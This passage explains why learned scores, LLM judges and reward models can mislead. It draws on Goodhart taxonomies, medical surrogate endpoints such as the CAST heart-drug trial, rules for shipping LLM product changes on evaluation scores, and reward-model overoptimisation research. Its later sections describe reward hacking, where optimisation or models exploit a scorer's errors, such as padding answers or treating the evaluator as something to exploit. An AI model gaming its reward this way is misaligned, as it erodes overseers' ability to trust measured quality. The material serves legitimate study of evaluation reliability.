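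| Has an upper limit | Exponential, with a moderate tail | Quality rises and then levels off |
| Has an upper limit | Power law, with a heavy tail | Quality rises and then falls back |
| Heavy tail | Power law with a lighter tail than quality | The correlation at the top approaches 1 |

The last row is encouraging for anyone looking for rare breakthroughs. If a few papers are worth far more than the rest, and the score's errors are less extreme than these differences in value, very high scores are especially reliable.

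The third row shows that selecting by score can fail even when the overall correlation is high. In one example, the score's correlation with quality is above 0.99 in the whole pool, but selecting a small enough top fraction does no better than picking at random. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than about $\sqrt{1/r^2-1}$ can be harmful. This threshold is 14% of the pool when the correlation $r$ is 0.99 and about half when it is 0.9. The rule is rough and comes from an approximation for very small errors, so it isn't useful for a score with a correlation of 0.5.

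Some evidence suggests that real scores have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two small reward models, one of them on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores looked approximately normal. Heavy-tailed errors would probably have produced heavy-tailed scores. But the models are old, and light tails guarantee success only if errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a counterexample in which the score has large, bell-shaped errors for items within one standard deviation of average quality and no errors for the rest. Nearly every item with an extremely high score is then an ordinary one that the score overrates, even though the score is exactly right for the best items.

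Grades on a scale from 1 to 10 can't be wrong by more than nine points, but a few overrated items can have a similar effect. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three kinds of chatbot answer. The score is partly quality and partly an irrelevant feature, which the rare third kind has in abundance:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Quality | Score |
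|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poor but overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The average quality is 0.743, and the score's correlation with quality is 0.88, higher than any of the scores for papers discussed so far. But always choosing the highest-scoring kind gives a quality of 0.4. Gans uses the example to show what can go wrong when a model is trained to maximise a score, but it works just as well for choosing from a pool. Suppose a program draws $N$ answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score:

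| Answers drawn | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality of the chosen answer | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Drawing a few answers helps because they usually include a good one and rarely an overrated one. With 19 or more draws, the selected answer's expected quality is lower than a random answer's, and with 100 draws there is an 87% chance that the selected answer is overrated.

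*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers training general-purpose AI systems can't know in advance where this turning point lies, because they have no mathematical description of the true goal and so can't know how the score's errors are distributed. The argument is weaker for a fixed pool, since experts can read the top items before anyone acts on the score. Experts should label some items from the very top of the ranking, because an overall correlation won't reveal the problem and a small random sample may contain no overrated items. If the top items are no better than the ones just below them, the cutoff is already too high.

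Having an expert rank a shortlist also helps here. In Gans's example, about two of 100 answers would be overrated and about 49 would be good. The ten with the highest scores would almost certainly include several good answers, and an expert could pick one of them.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which relying on a measure can go wrong:

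| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing large errors in their favour | The best-scored of 100 proposals is only half as far above average as its score |
| Extremal | Selection reaches items for which the score and quality are related differently | A score learned from ten-page papers favours length, and a rambling 200-page paper comes first |
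| Causal | Someone changes an item in a way that raises its score but not its quality | A program lengthens its answers because informative answers tended to be long |
| Adversarial | People with other goals take advantage of the measure | Officials pay a bounty for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it |

The causal example is adapted from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and the cobra example comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India. In a fixed pool where nobody reacts to the score, only regressional and extremal failures can occur. Causal failure requires someone to revise the items or train a model to produce new ones, and adversarial failure requires people with a stake in the result.

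*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* fairly objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. In Goodhart's case, a relationship between money and interest rates broke down after the Bank of England relied on it. In the foundation's case, the relationship between score and quality is the same for the winner as for the rest of the pool, so the winner disappoints only someone who took its score at face value.

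*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", while Manheim and Garrabrant write that it can't be avoided. Both are right in a sense, because Bayes' rule gives the foundation an accurate forecast of its winner's quality, but finding a better winner takes more information about the proposals. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate. A correction fitted to ordinary papers may be badly wrong for a 200-page one, and no one could tell that from the data on ordinary papers.

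## Testing whether a higher score after a change means a better result

People use learned scores to judge changes as well as to choose from a fixed pool. For example, they may check whether a second draft improves on the first or whether a new prompt makes a chatbot more helpful. For this, changes in the score need to agree with experts' judgement of whether the result improved, and they may not, even if the score ranks existing items well.

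Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink because waiting to see who lives longer would take years.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and raised deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, irregular heartbeats, and these people have a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths. Nobody knew whether they did, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged.

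The trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs. Doctors first checked that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient. Only patients who passed this check went on to receive either the drug or a placebo at random. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, went so badly that the researchers stopped giving them early. Journal Watch reports the final count of deaths after an average of ten months, which breaks down as follows:

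| Cause of death | 755 patients on a drug | 743 patients on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The extra heartbeats were a warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them. But patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo, and most of their deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

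### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In the same year as CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a good surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, Prentice required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition for this, now called Prentice's criterion, is that the treatment should tell us nothing more about the outcome once we know the surrogate. In simplified notation, with $Y$ for the outcome, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the treatment,

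$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S).$$

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. For a quality score, the criterion means that two papers with the same score should be equally good on average, even if one reached that score only after a program rewrote it. A score that rises with length fails this test when the program pads a weak paper until it scores as well as a thorough one.

A treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate leads to a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why improving a surrogate may not improve the outcome as expected.

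The treatment may affect the outcome directly, as a drug with lethal side effects does. Similarly, an edit may make a paper's abstract clearer but delete an important caveat. The surrogate and the outcome may also have a common cause, such as a patient's general health, so that they are correlated even if changing one doesn't affect the other. Finally, people may react to the surrogate. If a tumour survives the first round of treatment, doctors may prescribe more aggressive therapy after surgery, which can compensate for the poor initial response. Likewise, an editor who finds extra reviewers for low-scoring papers could weaken the link between a paper's first score and its final quality.

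Prentice's criterion is hard to verify because researchers would have to show that the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate. Buyse and colleagues note that this requires assumptions that no data can test.

### Validation across many trials

Buyse and others therefore use a more practical test, which needs many randomised trials instead of one. Each trial measures the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome well across past trials, it should also do so in a new trial of a similar treatment. This relationship between the effects is called trial-level surrogacy, and it is the medical version of agreement on changes. Researchers usually measure it with $R^2$, the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean perfect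 prediction.

Buyse and colleagues review several cancer surrogates, and *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* covers one for kidney disease:

| Surrogate | Outcome it stands in for | Trials | Trial-level $R^2$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour left at surgery, breast cancer | Survival without a relapse or similar event | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
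| Survival without disease, HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Survival without the disease progressing, colorectal cancer, older trials | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| The same, in a more recent analysis | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
| Slower loss of kidney function over three years | Kidney failure or severe decline | 66 | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00) |

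The first row is the closest medical parallel to a score that ranks items well but can't show whether a change is an improvement. Patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients, so a doctor could use this surrogate to tell which patients were likely to do well. But treatments that made more tumours disappear did not reliably prevent more relapses, so a drug company could not use it to tell which treatment was better.

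The kidney surrogate has held up across an unusually large body of evidence, covering 186,312 participants and 17 kinds of treatment (Odler and Fu, 2024, *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*). If a treatment slows the yearly loss of filtering capacity by 0.75 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size), the rate of kidney failure or severe decline falls by about 23% on average. Treatments that don't slow the loss have little effect on that rate, which suggests that these treatments rarely help or harm the kidneys in other ways.

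A surrogate can also stop working. The colorectal surrogate worked well when patients had few treatment options after their cancer progressed. Buyse and colleagues suggest that its $R^2$ fell as doctors gained more options, because later outcomes then depended less on the first treatment. A new drug that works by a different mechanism can also break the relationship between a surrogate and the outcome it stands in for.

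Drug regulators have found that improving a surrogate measure doesn't always bring the expected benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug early because it improves a surrogate, on condition that later trials confirm the benefit. Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, count 31 cancer drugs and nine others whose early approval the agency has withdrawn, and they connect the withdrawals to confirmatory trials that found no benefit. They don't say how many drugs the agency approved this way, so their count doesn't give a failure rate.

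### Learning from past changes to an LLM product

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the same approach to products built on large language models. The main example is a customer support agent. Its developers regularly change its prompt or model, and an LLM judge scores sample replies before and after each change. The developers care about the share of customers whose problem the agent solves without passing them to a person and without their coming back within seven days. They can measure this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the new or old version. Such tests take time, so the developers want to know when the score alone is enough to release ("ship") a change.

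The developers need to know how likely a change is to be useless or harmful, given how much it raised the score. If $X$ is the measured change in the score and $\tau_Y$ is the true effect on customers, this is

$$P(\tau_Y \le 0 \mid X = x).$$

The developers can learn this probability only from past changes for which they have both a score change and an A/B result, and they need many of these to see how much the results scatter. Checking that the judge agrees with people about individual replies doesn't provide it, and neither does Prentice's criterion. Schultzberg constructs an example in which every change affects customers entirely through the score, so the criterion holds within every experiment. But a higher score leads to better outcomes in half of the experiments and worse outcomes in the other half, so the size of a rise in the score doesn't indicate whether the change helped.

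Noise makes the relationship in such a record look weaker than it is. A score change is uncertain because the judge sees only a sample of replies, and an A/B result is uncertain because the test includes only some customers. If $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between changes, then

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2_{\text{true}}.$$

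In Schultzberg's example, true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points) and measurement error adds 1, so $\kappa_S = 4/5 = 0.8$. True effects on customers have a variance of 0.09 and measurement error adds 0.09, so $\kappa_Y = 0.5$. A true $R^2$ of 0.6 therefore appears as $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and a team that didn't correct for noise might give up on a useful score. To correct for it, the team subtracts the error variances, which it can estimate from its sample sizes, from the measured variances. $R^2$ is the square of the covariance between the two measurements, divided by the product of their variances. The covariance needs no correction if the errors are unrelated, and its square is 0.216. $R^2$ is $0.216/(5 \times 0.18) = 0.24$ before the correction and $0.216/(4 \times 0.09) = 0.6$ after it.

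Schultzberg then assumes that the effects follow bell curves and derives a rule with three possible decisions. In the example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the share of solved problems by 0.05 points. The expected effect of a new change and the risk that it doesn't help are then:

| Rise in the score, in points | Expected rise in solved problems, in points | Chance that the change is useless or harmful |
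|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 2% |

If the developers accept a risk of at most 10%, they can ship any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points, reject any that lowers it by at least 3.02, and A/B test the rest. Under this rule they ship 14% of changes, reject 6% and test 80%, even though most people who build scores would be satisfied with an $R^2$ of 0.6. With an $R^2$ of 0.9 they could decide on 43% of changes without a test, and with 0.3 only 3%. Scoring more replies also helps, because halving the error in the score change lowers the threshold for shipping from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

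These figures assume that the developers know the true relationship, but in practice they have to estimate it. Schultzberg simulated this with a risk limit of 5%. The rule stayed within the limit on average, but 20% of the records of 100 past changes produced a rule that exceeded it. With records of 400 past changes, the share fell to 6%, but few teams have run that many comparable A/B tests.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes five support agents that developers improved using LLM judges before release. All five raised customer satisfaction in use. This is some evidence that scores can guide this kind of work, but it doesn't show whether a larger gain in the score means a larger gain in satisfaction, or how often a small gain in the score would mislead.

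### Misleading records of past changes

A useless score can look excellent when it is tested on a record that mixes different kinds of change. Suppose switching to a stronger model usually raises both the score and the share of solved problems greatly, while rewording the prompt usually lowers both. Within each group, the score might not predict which changes are better. Schultzberg gives a case like this in which the $R^2$ is 0 within each group but 0.81 when the groups are combined. Despite the high combined figure, a team could not use such a score to choose between two prompts.

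Many benchmarks compare very different models. A benchmark that correctly ranks a weak model below a strong one may still not detect whether a small edit helped.

A team can also distort its record by running A/B tests only on changes that had already raised the score, because the recorded score changes then cover a narrow range. Subtracting the usual error variance from the variance of those changes can remove too much and produce an apparent $R^2$ of 1. The corrected estimate can also be too high if the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures, because a lucky batch of customers then raises both numbers.

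### A judge that is harder on the new version

An LLM judge's mistakes do little harm to a comparison if they are equally common for both versions. Suppose the judge passes 90% of acceptable replies and correctly fails 95% of unacceptable ones, and that a change raises the true share of acceptable replies from 63% to 65%. The judge's pass rates are then

$$0.90 \times 0.63 + 0.05 \times 0.37 = 58.55\%$$

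for the old version and

$$0.90 \times 0.65 + 0.05 \times 0.35 = 60.25\%$$

for the new one. The gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. If the judge shrinks every change by the same proportion, the developers can allow for it.

Now suppose that the new version writes in a style the judge likes slightly less, so that it passes only 87% of the new version's acceptable replies. The new pass rate is

$$0.87 \times 0.65 + 0.05 \times 0.35 = 58.30\%.$$

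The same real gain of 2.0 points now appears as a loss of 0.25. Scoring more replies would only make the developers more confident in the wrong answer. The Rogan–Gladen correction wouldn't help if they used one pair of error rates for both versions. Even if the developers knew that the judge's error rates differed by no more than three points between versions, they could conclude only that the true change lay between a loss of 3.8 points and a gain of 3.2.

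Such a bias is plausible because LLM judges sometimes give higher scores to text that resembles their own, and switching the product to another model changes its style. To correct for it, experts can label replies from both versions so that the judge's error rates can be estimated separately for each. Measuring a difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point would require about 2,000 acceptable replies from each version, and experts would have to read about 3,100 from each to find them. Their labels alone would then measure the true gain with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the judge would add little. For small changes to a product, a difference of a few points in an LLM judge's pass rate is therefore weak evidence of a better result unless past changes of the same kind have shown that such differences matter.

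### Headlines that were clear but not clicked

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. For each of 183 tests, the small model GPT-4o-mini rated two headlines from 0 to 100, and Schultzberg compared the difference in ratings with the difference in clicks. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise would have shrunk the true $R^2$ by only about a third, and the corrected value was still only 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could replace another without a test only if it scored at least 134 points higher, which is impossible on this scale, so every headline needed an A/B test.

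However, the score and the outcome measured different things. The judge rated how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, but people may click on a headline because it holds back the point. The result shows that the rule rejects a score when past data give no reason to rely on it, but not how well an LLM could predict clicks if asked to.

### Losing feedback once the score decides

When developers ship changes based on the score alone, they don't run A/B tests on those changes, so they don't learn whether the score predicted their effect correctly. New test results come only from changes with middling scores. The score could become useless for the changes that raise it most, and the remaining tests might not show it.

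Schultzberg simulated this with rounds of 150 candidate changes. From the seventh round on, among changes that truly raised the score by more than two points, larger rises no longer brought customers more benefit, and the largest brought the least. This could happen if developers began tailoring their changes to the judge. About 19 changes a round still passed the rule and shipped, and 31% of them were useless or harmful, although the rule was supposed to guarantee at most 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in fewer than 2% of simulated runs.

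Testing a random sample of the changes that the rule would have shipped solves most of this problem. When 40% of them went to an A/B test anyway, the developers detected the failure in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds. During such an audit, they can give most customers the change and keep a small group on the old version for comparison. A smaller sample would also work but would take longer.

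A journal that rejected low-scoring papers without anyone reading them would lose feedback in the same way. It would have reviews only of the remaining papers, so it would not learn whether any it had rejected were good.

### Two scorers, the same papers and different edits

Someone revising a paper could face a similar problem when a fast score stands in for a slow one. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether a fast classifier could choose edits in place of two slower models. The classifier predicts acceptance at ICLR from word frequencies and simple features such as the number of figures. The slower models are acceptance predictors from PaperScorer, by Konan and colleagues, one trained on ICLR papers and the other on a wider collection of machine-learning papers.

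On 1,667 existing papers, the classifier's ranking correlated at 0.73 with the ICLR model's and at 0.55 with the other model's. Yang and Wang then had an LLM rewrite single paragraphs to sound more convincing to reviewers without changing any facts or making any claim stronger. Software checked that numbers, equations and citations were unchanged, and a second LLM checked the meaning. This left 3,321 rewrites of 198 papers. For each paper, the researchers ranked the rewrites by how much they changed each scorer's score, then correlated the rankings.

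| Scorers compared | Correlation on existing papers | Average correlation on rewrites (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and ICLR model | 0.73 | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Classifier and the other model | 0.55 | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.02) |
| The two PaperScorer models | 0.63 | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.09) |

The classifier showed no detectable agreement with either model about which rewrites raise the score. When it chose the best of five rewrites, it did no better for either model than picking one at random. The two PaperScorer models barely agreed with each other, although they are versions of the same language model.

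The rewrites column comes from a second round of scoring. The planned tests used bfloat16, a fast number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and the rounding errors were larger than most of the effects. The ICLR model's score changes in this format had a correlation of only 0.28 with those at full precision. Yang and Wang therefore scored everything again with 32-bit numbers, and agreement remained near zero. This second analysis was not part of their original plan, but the result would have meant little without it.

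At full precision the effects were still small. A typical rewrite moved a PaperScorer score by 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a single space between two sentences moved it about half as much. Choosing the best of five rewrites by PaperScorer's own score gained less than two points over choosing one at random.

Yang and Wang tested whether the scorers disagreed simply because their scores were erratic. They added a space elsewhere in the rewritten papers and ranked the rewrites again. For each PaperScorer model, the new ranking had a correlation of about 0.75 with the old one, so its preferences were fairly stable, whatever they were based on. The method can also detect agreement between scorers. When the researchers deleted more and more paragraphs from a paper, the changes in the different scorers' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.65. When they scrambled the words of one paragraph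 at a time, the two PaperScorer models had a correlation of 0.23 on which scrambled paragraphs lowered the score most, but the classifier agreed with neither.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that the training labels contain very little information about edits. They record whether a conference accepted a paper, not which version of a paragraph is better, so models can learn to predict decisions equally well and still respond differently to rewording. Yang and Wang trained two copies of the classifier on separate halves of its data and found that the copies agreed only weakly about the rewrites, which gives this explanation some support.

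Nobody judged whether the rewrites made the papers better, so the study can't show which scorer, if any, was right. Its results do limit how many of them can be right. If two scorers' errors are unrelated, the correlation between the scorers is the product of their correlations with quality. If the classifier's correlation with the true quality of the rewrites were 0.5, the ICLR model's could hardly be more than 0.06. The rewrites may also have all been about equally good, in which case no scorer could have ranked them meaningfully by quality.

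The study covered only small wording changes by a single LLM, and three fairly simple scorers. Few papers had enough rewrites that moved a score by more than an added space usually does. For those papers, the estimates were less precise but still consistent with only weak agreement between the classifier and either model, with a correlation of at most about 0.17. Larger revisions may produce more agreement. In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), which Yang and Wang cite, two LLM reviewers' scores for original papers had a correlation of 0.80, but the gains they gave to revisions of whole papers had correlations between 0.09 and 0.42. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) also found that AI reviewers agreed only weakly about which papers gained or lost most from changes in rhetoric, even when their average scores moved in the same direction. The loss of agreement is therefore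 not unique to PaperScorer, but its size varies.

### How to test a score on changes

Suppose a journal wants to let a program revise the prose of accepted papers and use a score to decide which revisions don't need an expert check. It could test the score in four steps.

1. **Define the class of changes.** The journal decides in advance which changes the test covers, such as revisions of wording by this program in biology papers. Evidence about one class may not apply to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors made this mistake with CAST itself when they extended its results to patients with quite different heart conditions.
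2. **Collect pairs.** The journal draws revisions at random from everything the program proposes, including those that lower the score. At least two experts compare each revision with the original, without knowing which is which or what the scores are, and say how much better or worse one version is. The program also scores each version more than once, so that the journal can measure the noise.
3. **Estimate the relationship.** The journal compares the change in score with the change that experts saw, and corrects for noise in both.
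4. **Set a threshold.** The journal decides what risk of accepting a harmful revision it can tolerate, finds the rise in the score that keeps the risk below this level, and checks the threshold on pairs that it didn't use to set it. Afterwards, it continues to send a random sample of the accepted revisions to experts.

Evidence that revisions usually help isn't enough for the second step. Readers preferred 79% of APRES's revisions to the originals, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the papers whose grades rose most also improved most.

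For the third step, suppose the journal has 200 pairs and the change in score correlates at 0.3 with the experts' average opinion of the change, so the observed $R^2$ is 0.09. If the reliability of the score change is 0.8 and that of the experts' average opinion is 0.4, the corrected $R^2$ is $0.09/(0.8 \times 0.4)$, or about 0.28.

In the fourth step, the share of revisions the journal can accept on the score alone depends heavily on how many of the program's revisions are improvements. With a risk limit of 10% and Schultzberg's bell-curve model, the journal could accept about 27% if four in five revisions are improvements, but fewer than 1% if only half are.

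The number of pairs also matters. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, gives ten trials as the minimum for validating a surrogate across trials. Ten pairs would be far too few to set a threshold, given how often Schultzberg's simulated rule went wrong with 100 pairs.

A journal that doesn't trust the bell curves can group the pairs by how much the score changed and count how often the experts preferred the higher-scoring version in each group. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) did this for machine translation systems. With BLEU, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, people agreed with the metric about which of two systems was better 70% of the time when the lead was about 1.3 points, and 80% of the time when it was 3.5 points. At a lead of 6 points, agreement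 was still below 90%.

This kind of counting requires few assumptions, but it needs many pairs, especially near the threshold. If experts judged 29 randomly chosen revisions above the threshold and found that all were improvements, the journal could be just over 95% confident that at least 90% of such revisions are improvements.

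## Training and revising against the score

The tests described so far involve one change at a time. Training a model on a score, or having a program repeatedly revise a text to raise its score, accumulates thousands of changes, and the outputs gradually become unlike any that experts have rated. Quality often still improves for a while, and the practical problem is knowing when to stop.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

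The simplest way to get higher-scoring text is best-of-$n$ sampling. A language model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Both methods move the answers away from those the starting model would have given. Researchers usually measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, and the probability after optimisation is $\pi(y \mid x)$, then

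$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose a model gives a detailed answer half the time and a brief one the other half. If training raises the share of detailed answers to 90%, the divergence is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or 0.37. If training makes a model always give an answer it used to give once in a thousand times, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or 6.9. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

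Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance. In the standard form, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training maximises

$$E[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a change that adds one unit of divergence has to raise the average score by more than 0.1 to be worth making. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If two answers were equally likely at first and one scores a point higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\lambda = 1$, and 7.4 times as likely at $\lambda = 0.5$.

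### A model standing in for people

Finding where quality stops improving would take a huge number of human judgements, because people would have to assess the answers at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained to predict the results. The researchers then optimised answers against a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

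The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two curves described the average gold score, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Both curves start at zero, the starting model's average, and are measured in standard deviations of gold scores. Each method has its own $\alpha$, which describes the early gain, and its own $\beta$, which describes how strongly the reward model's errors lower quality later. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

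To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, to zero. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$, that means $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 and about 1,400 answers per prompt. A less robust reward model might have $\beta = 0.25$, which would put the peak at only 34 answers:

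| Answers drawn per prompt | KL divergence | Gold score if $\beta = 0.16$ | Gold score if $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 34 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Most of the gain comes early. With the better reward model, ten answers per prompt give 72% of the best possible improvement, and drawing far too many reduces it only slightly. With the worse one, drawing 60,000 answers per prompt would leave almost no improvement. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so the right stopping point for reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to $\beta$.

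Larger reward models reached higher peaks and lost less afterwards. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

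If quality and the score's errors were independent and normally distributed, selecting harder on the score would never lower expected quality, so the fall in quality needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal failure, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

The gold model made the experiment affordable but is also its main weakness. It imitates human preferences imperfectly, and the experiment counts an answer that exploits its errors as good. The gold and smaller models also share an architecture, so they may share errors. Human ratings might therefore have peaked earlier than the gold model's scores. The models producing the answers were also not capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and the researchers warn that the curves may not hold for models that are. Wang and colleagues argue that current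 models can already treat the evaluator as something to exploit.

Direct alignment methods train a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, but they still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods well. Smaller models were more prone to exaggerate simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

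### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the reward comes from $M$ comparisons and the trained model may move a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

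$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit has two parts because improvement can be restricted either by how far the model may move from its starting point or by how much data it has. A model that stays close to its starting point can't favour good answers very strongly, however accurately it can identify them. The data also limit improvement because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and, in this simplified setting, provide no information about the rest. The model can at most choose the best answer it has information about, and the maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws.

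Suppose 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt. With 10,000 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 3.3 standard deviations, and raising the divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 3.9, and another tenfold increase brings it to 4.5. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow roughly as $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, that would mean drawing about ten times as many answers with ten times as many comparisons.

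The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the data for that model hardly distinguish the two curves. Returns diminish steeply under both. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added enough noise to the gold model's choices to change a third of the labels.

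The formula gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain why quality falls. In the proof, the reward is the best possible estimate of each answer's quality given the comparisons, so the average score of the chosen answers equals their average quality. Optimising harder against such a score can stop improving quality but can't lower it. Real reward models, however, overrate some unusual answers, and optimisation favours those answers. The experiments used no human labels, and the researchers simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers from the starting model instead of training it. They also added comparisons by adding prompts, so some of the benefit may come from the greater variety of prompts.

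### Rubrics and LLM judges as rewards

Many developers now use an LLM judge to set the reward, often with a separate rubric for each prompt. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics are harder to exploit than a single overall score, because they give feedback on each dimension and people can read and correct them. It also cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible goal the list fails to capture.

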